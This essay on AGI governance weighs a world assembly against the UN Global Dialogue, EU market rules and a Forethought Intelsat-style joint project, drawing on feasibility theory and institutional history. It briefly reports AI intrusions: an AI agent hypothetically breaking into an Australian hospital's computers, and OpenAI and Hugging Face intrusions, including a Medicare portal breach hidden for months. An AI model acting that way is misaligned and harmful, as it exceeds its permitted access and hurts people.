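### Chips and people

Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train AI models, and a few places outside the United States are essential to making them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive chemical used in the printing, as well as the machines that apply it.

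In principle, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands could slow American AI development more than the whole EU market could, but they have used their position to support American policy. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chip-making equipment after the United States pressed them to keep it from China. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, and Japan relies on it for defence. The most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over their export.

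An embargo would also take effect slowly. Companies could keep training models on the chips they already had, perhaps for several years, and would stockpile more if they saw an embargo coming. It could therefore slow the growth of computing power but would be a poor way to stop a training run that begins next month.

Skilled people are the third source of leverage. Many leading researchers at American AI companies come from other countries, a large number of them from China. But a democratic government cannot order its citizens to stop working for OpenAI, so it could not withdraw their labour on an assembly's behalf. The researchers themselves could refuse to work on a training run that an assembly had condemned. OpenAI's staff showed the power of such a refusal in 2023, when their threat to leave helped to bring Altman back.

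### Whether governments would lend their leverage

Governments control this leverage, apart from the researchers' labour, and an assembly could use it only if those governments allowed it. In a 700-seat assembly that gave each state two seats and divided the rest by population, the Netherlands would have two or three seats and Japan six or seven. Taiwan is not a UN member and would probably have none, because China would object. The three places that matter most to the supply of chips would therefore have about nine of the 700 votes.

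A Dutch government seems unlikely to let that assembly decide when ASML must stop selling to its customers. The Netherlands would lose the sales and suffer any American retaliation, while Indians and Brazilians, who would lose little, would cast most of the votes.

Governments do sometimes give up control over trade, however. EU members handed most of their trade policy to the Union, and since 2009 the European Parliament has been able to reject trade agreements. It rejected one on counterfeit goods in 2012. UN members must also impose the sanctions the Security Council orders, whether or not they have a seat on it. But EU members received a common market in return for their trade powers, and most UN members had no better alternative in 1945.

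Governments might accept an AI treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals and barred members from buying them from countries outside the treaty. Governments accepted this trade rule when they joined, so they would not later face an order they had never agreed to. An AI treaty could bar members from buying models from any company that trained above an agreed level of risk, wherever the training took place. Inspectors or courts would decide when the rule applied.

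An assembly would play a smaller role in such a system. It could recommend where to set the limit, and member governments could promise to respond publicly, perhaps within 60 days, if they chose a different one. Ministers would keep control of the leverage, and they would probably offer no more than this to a body they could not control. However, the United States supported the ozone treaty and would probably oppose this one.

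### How long institutions take

Some international bodies have begun work within two years, while others have taken decades.

| Institution | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Expert report, September 2024 | Members appointed, February 2026 | 17 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | President Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | Founding treaty in force, July 1957 | Under 4 years |
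| International Criminal Court | Trinidad and Tobago's proposal, 1989 | Founding treaty in force, July 2002 | About 13 years |
| European Parliament | First meeting, 1952 | First veto over legislation, 1993 | 41 years |
| UN Parliamentary Assembly | Campaign launched, April 2007 | Not founded by late 2026 | Over 19 years |

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI was set up quickly because it only advises, so the United States could vote against it without needing to stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency had American sponsorship from the start. The campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly has no government behind it, so its 19 years are weak evidence of how long it would take to found an assembly once some governments wanted one.

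The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, is the best comparison for a body founded over American objections. After years of preparation, governments adopted its treaty in Rome in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China voting against. The treaty took effect less than four years later, after 60 states had ratified it, and the court gave its first verdict in 2012.

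The International Criminal Court can try people from countries that never joined it, if they commit crimes on a member's territory. A similar rule for AI would let members act against an American company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Australia. But in 2002 Congress authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the court, and in 2020 and again from 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on court officials. An assembly that claimed similar power over American companies could expect similar treatment.

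Governments can be slow even when they negotiate only with each other. In November 2026 the UN postponed a discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to the Russian site 72news.

### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by about 20 years, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028. The site's forecast for a stricter definition, which also requires controlling a robot well enough to assemble a model car, was October 2032.

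The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

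Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, so they may be unusually interested in AI and expect AGI early. The institute's experts may expect it too late, since the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Planning around only one of the two dates would therefore be risky.

If AGI comes by about 2030, a world assembly with binding power over the United States would be close to impossible to establish in time. If creating it took as long as creating the International Criminal Court, work begun in 2027 would finish in about 2040. Trump will be president until January 2029, which leaves his successor a year or two to sign a treaty, win a vote in Congress and pass the law to enforce it. Governments can move much faster when they agree. The US Senate approved the UN Charter about a month after its signing in 1945, but that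 followed years of American planning and a world war.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit the most dangerous AI training runs would be a more realistic aim for 2030, since it needs the consent of only two governments. Other countries could adopt market rules together without waiting for either. An advisory assembly could also exist by then if a government sponsored it soon. If the General Assembly passed a resolution in 2027 and members were appointed in 2028, the assembly would have about two years to hold hearings.

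**If AGI comes near 2050**, a binding assembly becomes possible but still unlikely. Any of the six presidential elections before then might bring in a government that wanted international control. Thirteen years would be enough to write and ratify a treaty, with a decade left to make it work. But an assembly that first met in 2028 and developed as slowly as the European Parliament would hold its first direct elections in 2055 and gain its first veto over laws in 2069. Campaigners would therefore need to get binding powers into the founding treaty.

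More time would also change who has leverage. Over 24 years other countries might build their own chip factories and chipmaking machines, which would make the Netherlands and Taiwan matter less. Companies outside the United States and China might catch up, and an agreement would then have to include them. Serious harm could come long before 2050, since the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions involved systems that fall well short of the institute's definition.

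### What an assembly could do without American consent

An advisory assembly would be useful on either timetable, and American opposition could not prevent it. Willing parliaments could start one informally, or governments could create one through the General Assembly or by treaty. The 22 governments that signed the declaration on human control would be obvious sponsors, though none has offered.

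A world assembly could hold hearings. In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, so company leaders will appear before a prominent international body even when no law requires it. Members of an assembly could have asked why OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal in June had stayed hidden from Australians until September.

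Some executives would refuse to appear. In November 2018 parliamentarians from nine countries met in London to question Facebook about disinformation. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, declined to come and sent a vice-president, and the members placed an empty chair behind his name card. When he appeared before leaders of the European Parliament that May, he heard all their questions before answering any, which let him skip the difficult ones. An assembly should insist on one question at a time, with a right to follow up.

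Members who also sit in national parliaments could bring the assembly evidence that it had no power to demand. Shortly before the London hearing, a British parliamentary committee forced an American software developer visiting the city to hand over internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit, and published some of them the next month. A Kenyan or Australian member of a world assembly could ask her own parliament to summon a company's local staff.

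The assembly could then publish what it learned, perhaps in a public register of AI intrusions that lists when each one happened and when the company told those affected. It might also publish companies' answers to the same questions side by side, and vote on how much risk a training run should carry. The European Commission can test models under the AI Act regardless of who raises a concern, so a well-documented finding could lead it to open an investigation. That would give the assembly some influence over companies that ignored its hearings but wanted European customers.

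Poorer countries would need help to take part on equal terms. Most countries sent delegations to the first Global Dialogue, but attending a two-day meeting costs much less than preparing to cross-examine an AI company. A Zambian member would need travel funding and technical advisers not paid by any company. If the founders did not provide these advisers, most of the difficult questions would come from countries that already have their own regulators.

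## What the ideal can do if it cannot be built soon

Governments could create an advisory assembly within a few years, but a world parliament with binding power over AGI will probably not exist by the time people need it. Whether campaigners should therefore stop talking about such a parliament depends on what obstacles it faces and whether an ideal can be useful before anyone can achieve it.

### Hard and soft constraints

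A political aim is feasible, roughly, if someone could actually bring it about. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith analyse feasibility as a relation between an agent, an outcome and the historical circumstances. In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), Gilabert adds a test, by which an agent has the power to bring about an outcome if the agent is able to try and would succeed if they tried.

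Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make an outcome impossible. No strike can win every worker in a country a wage above the national average. Soft constraints, such as a country's economy and political culture, only make an outcome less likely, and people can change them. A union will struggle to recruit where workers see each other as competitors, but it may still succeed. Feasibility also depends on time. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) gives the example of someone who knows no Portuguese and cannot speak it fluently today, but might after years of study.

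Most of the obstacles to a world parliament over AGI are soft.

| Obstacle | Kind | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States refuses to be bound | Soft | A new president, a serious accident, or proof that China would stop too |
| Many governments do not allow free elections | Soft | Political change in those countries |
| People do not trust foreign voters enough to obey them | Soft | Decades of institutions that work, or a very narrow task |
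| No court or police force would enforce the votes | Soft | A treaty, and national laws to carry it out |
| Countries differ in size, so seats cannot be equal for both people and states | Hard | Nothing |
| A vote cannot undo a fatal training run | Hard | Nothing |

The hard constraints limit the design of a world parliament but do not rule one out. Its founders would have to choose between representing people equally and representing states equally, and the parliament would need the power to act before a training run began.

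That is less encouraging than it sounds, because all four soft obstacles would have to be overcome. If each had an even chance of being overcome by 2040, and the chances were independent, the chance of overcoming all four would be only about 6%. They are probably linked, though, since an accident that frightened Washington might also make Americans readier to accept foreign inspectors. Gilabert accepts that people may treat a slow-changing condition as fixed when they plan for the foreseeable future, and an obstacle that takes 30 years to shift is effectively a hard one for someone who expects AGI in four.

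The political theorist David Wiens doubts the distinction, because money, institutions and motivation are finite and there are hard limits to what people can do with them. He also points out that people may be able to achieve two goals separately but not together. Silva replies that some of these limits can be hard while others are soft, and that feasibility depends on whose resources are in question. A volunteer group may lack the means to change a country's health system, but a senator can help change it by voting for a bill.

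By the same reasoning, a binding assembly is far out of reach for Democracy Without Borders, but an American president and Congress that wanted one could remove the largest obstacle themselves. It is harder to say what is feasible for "the world". Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that most accounts of feasibility presuppose an agent, while many political groups are too disunited to be one. The world's states cannot try to found a parliament together until some of them organise the rest.

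### What an ideal is for

People can use even an ideal they cannot reach to rank the arrangements on offer, work out what to prepare, and test claims that someone is acting for humanity.

Gilabert distinguishes two ways to rank outcomes. An evaluative judgement compares them as if people could have any of them, while a prescriptive judgement also considers the odds of getting each. Strikers may agree that a 20% raise would be better than 10%, and still ask for 10% because they are poor and much more likely to get it. Knowing that 20% would be better is still useful, because it helps them choose among smaller offers and notice when conditions improve.

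The arrangements worth ranking for AGI include the UN's Global Dialogue, the EU's market rules, the proposed AI Assembly and a joint project in which several governments would build AGI together.

### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they used the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

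Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this could be a model for AGI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) left the voting shares to later work, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes some:

- The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and votes would follow equity.
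- Eight other founders would share 15%. They are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which either share intelligence with Washington or matter to the supply of chips.
- Countries "in good standing", which agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, would share 10%, half of it equally and half by population.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would have no votes.

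A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which laboratory gets the contract, what limits to place on the AI's aims, and when to deploy a model or release its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Starting a training run is not on the list, although a policy on safe development would need two-thirds of the votes.

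Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions should secure most of the benefits of an international project, and that leaving daily control with the United States makes American consent more likely. The group calls the work unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it.

Companies would have no votes, and apparently neither would countries that merely received free equity. Before any other government bought in, the United States would therefore have 52 of the 67 percentage points that counted, or about 78%, which is more than two-thirds. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in Forethought's own note leaves that rule out. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly all of the other founders' 15% to reach two-thirds, unless later buyers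 supported it.

Under Forethought's proposal, Kenya would get about 0.06% of the equity for being in good standing. India would get about 0.9%, although a government would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board. The shares are meant to spread the wealth from AGI and might be worth a great deal, but they would not give Kenyans or Indians a say.

### Four arrangements scored

The table scores each arrangement from 0 to 3 by how much it would give people outside the United States. The scores are rough judgements.

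| Arrangement | Who has a representative | How equally | Over which AGI decisions | With what force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 2: most governments; groups can send submissions | 1: states equal, people not | 0: none on training or release | 0: none | 3 |
| EU market rules | 1: EU citizens, about 6% of non-Americans | 2: elected governments and Parliament, with extra seats for small countries | 1: sale in the EU, not training | 3: fines and withdrawal of models | 7 |
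| Intelsat-style project | 1: eight founding countries, about 5% of non-Americans, and governments that buy in | 1: by investment | 3: the AI's aims, deployment and safety policy | 2: binding, while the United States cooperates | 7 |
| AI Assembly | 2: probably parliamentarians from most countries, not all freely elected | 2: depends on the seat formula | 3: inspection of civilian and military AI | 1: advice | 8 |

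The AI Assembly scores at least as well as the Global Dialogue on every test, so a cosmopolitan democrat should prefer it if both are available, however they weigh the tests. The other comparisons depend on who is making them. A German would have a vote under the EU's rules and in the Intelsat-style project, and might reasonably prefer either to an assembly that could only advise. A Kenyan would have no vote under the EU's rules, and would have one in the project only if her government bought a share.

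Adding up the scores is also doubtful, because giving everyone a seat matters little in a body that decides nothing. Multiplying them would give the Dialogue a score of zero, which seems about right, and the AI Assembly would still rank first.

But this ranks the options only by how good they would be. The EU's rules already exist, whereas the AI Assembly would need the United States and China to accept inspections of their military AI. A Kenyan campaigner with limited money might do more good by persuading her own government and its neighbours to adopt market rules together, even if she thinks the assembly would be better.

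### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may not improve the outcome. This casts doubt on any ranking of this sort. Suppose a monopoly runs a polluting industry. Ideally there would be competition and a tax on pollution. If the government cannot introduce the tax, breaking up the monopoly may make things worse, because competing firms would sell more and pollute more.

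The AI Assembly comes first in the table because it looks most like a world parliament, but ranking it first for that reason may be a mistake. The ideal includes both free elections everywhere and seats in proportion to population. While much of the world has no free elections, proportional seats would treat people more equally but give more of the chamber to delegates whom governments had effectively chosen. Members from democracies would have a smaller share than under a formula that favours small states. Making the assembly's votes binding would also bring it closer to the ideal, and might be worse still.

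This is a good objection to counting resemblances, but not to having an ideal. People can compare whole arrangements by how well each serves the ideal's purposes, which are to protect people from dangers that others create and to let them help decide how much danger to accept. Gilabert's rankings compare whole outcomes in this way. We cannot call an arrangement second best without some view of what it should achieve.

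The reply does make ranking harder, because it requires predictions that people will disagree about. A treaty between the United States and China on dangerous training runs would score zero on representation for other countries, yet it might protect Kenyans much better than an assembly whose advice nobody took.

### Duties to prepare

Gilabert argues that when people cannot yet do what justice requires, they may have "dynamic duties" to make it more achievable. He imagines Celeste, a gifted party leader who fears that years in power will corrupt her. She may be right to step down in favour of a less talented successor, but she should also work to change the party's rules so that power corrupts its leaders less.

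For AGI, such duties would fall mainly on governments that already have some influence. They could pay for the advisers that parliaments in poorer countries lack and develop ways to inspect data centres without exposing secrets. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, call for trained regulators, judges and parliamentarians, and for tests of AI systems in local languages. These measures would be useful even if no world parliament ever met, which matters when the chance of one is small.

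Governments that sign an unequal agreement could also insist that it expire. Intelsat's founders accepted American dominance under interim terms that required a new negotiation. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought's draft treaty would similarly expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

The precedent may not carry over, as Forethought recognises. In 1964 both sides expected America's technical lead to shrink, so the United States was willing to give up later influence for early control. An AGI project might widen the lead of whoever controlled it, and an American government with such a lead would have little reason to renegotiate. The other founders would need protection that did not depend on American goodwill. Forethought suggests splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders and giving each government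 a switch that could shut down the data centres, though it concedes that the United States might not agree to the switches.

### Acting for humanity

Forethought proposes an international project to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". It calls its own list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the list as possibly the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI. Forethought deserves credit for this candour, since most people who claim to act for humanity are less explicit about whom they left out.

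A claim to be building AGI for humanity can mean that humanity will benefit, or that humanity has authorised the project. A company that cures a disease helps patients who never voted for it, but it cannot cite their gratitude as permission to take a lethal risk. The ideal of a world parliament makes it easy to ask who gave permission. For AGI, it nearly always comes from shareholders, executives or one government.

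Gilabert thinks that people who are better off under an arrangement that falls short of justice should show some humility towards the rest. For those building AGI, this could mean publishing their estimates of the risk, answering objections from abroad, and describing their authority as temporary. A company could start doing these things now, though they would not give anyone a vote.

### When a weak assembly is worse than none

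An advisory assembly could undermine this use of the ideal, since a company could cite it as proof of consultation even after ignoring everything its members said. An advisory body is worse than none when the following conditions hold together:

- Companies or governments can present its existence, or its members' attendance, as consent.
- It cannot publicly refuse. Its funders may control the agenda, for example, or it may speak only by consensus.
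- Nobody has to answer it, and its objections do not reach anyone who could act on them.
- It takes the place of something stronger, such as a law or treaty that would otherwise have gone ahead.

An assembly that misleads nobody and displaces nothing is at worst a waste of money. One that can publicly refuse consent may be valuable even without power. If it votes against a training run and the company goes ahead anyway, the company can no longer plausibly claim that humanity is behind it, as it could have if nobody had asked. The founding resolution should therefore let members set their own agenda, require written replies and a record of every vote, and state that taking part does not amount to consent.

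The Global Dialogue meets some of these conditions, since it takes no votes and no company has to reply to it. Bąk and colleagues, writing just before its first session, feared an event "widely attended, diplomatically discussed and generally ignored in substance". They wanted a short list of tasks with a named person responsible for each, regular reports, and a formal way to bring outsiders' evidence into the discussions. But the United States opposes binding global rules, so the Dialogue has probably not displaced anything stronger, and it is hard to argue that people would be better off without it.

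The danger may be greater in the Intelsat-style project, although its members would have real votes. The Netherlands would help secure the project's supply of chips and ban the most advanced training at home. In return it would get a small share of the votes and a say in major decisions. If the final treaty dropped the rule about six founders, the Dutch government could find that it had given up its main leverage and lent its name to decisions it could not block.
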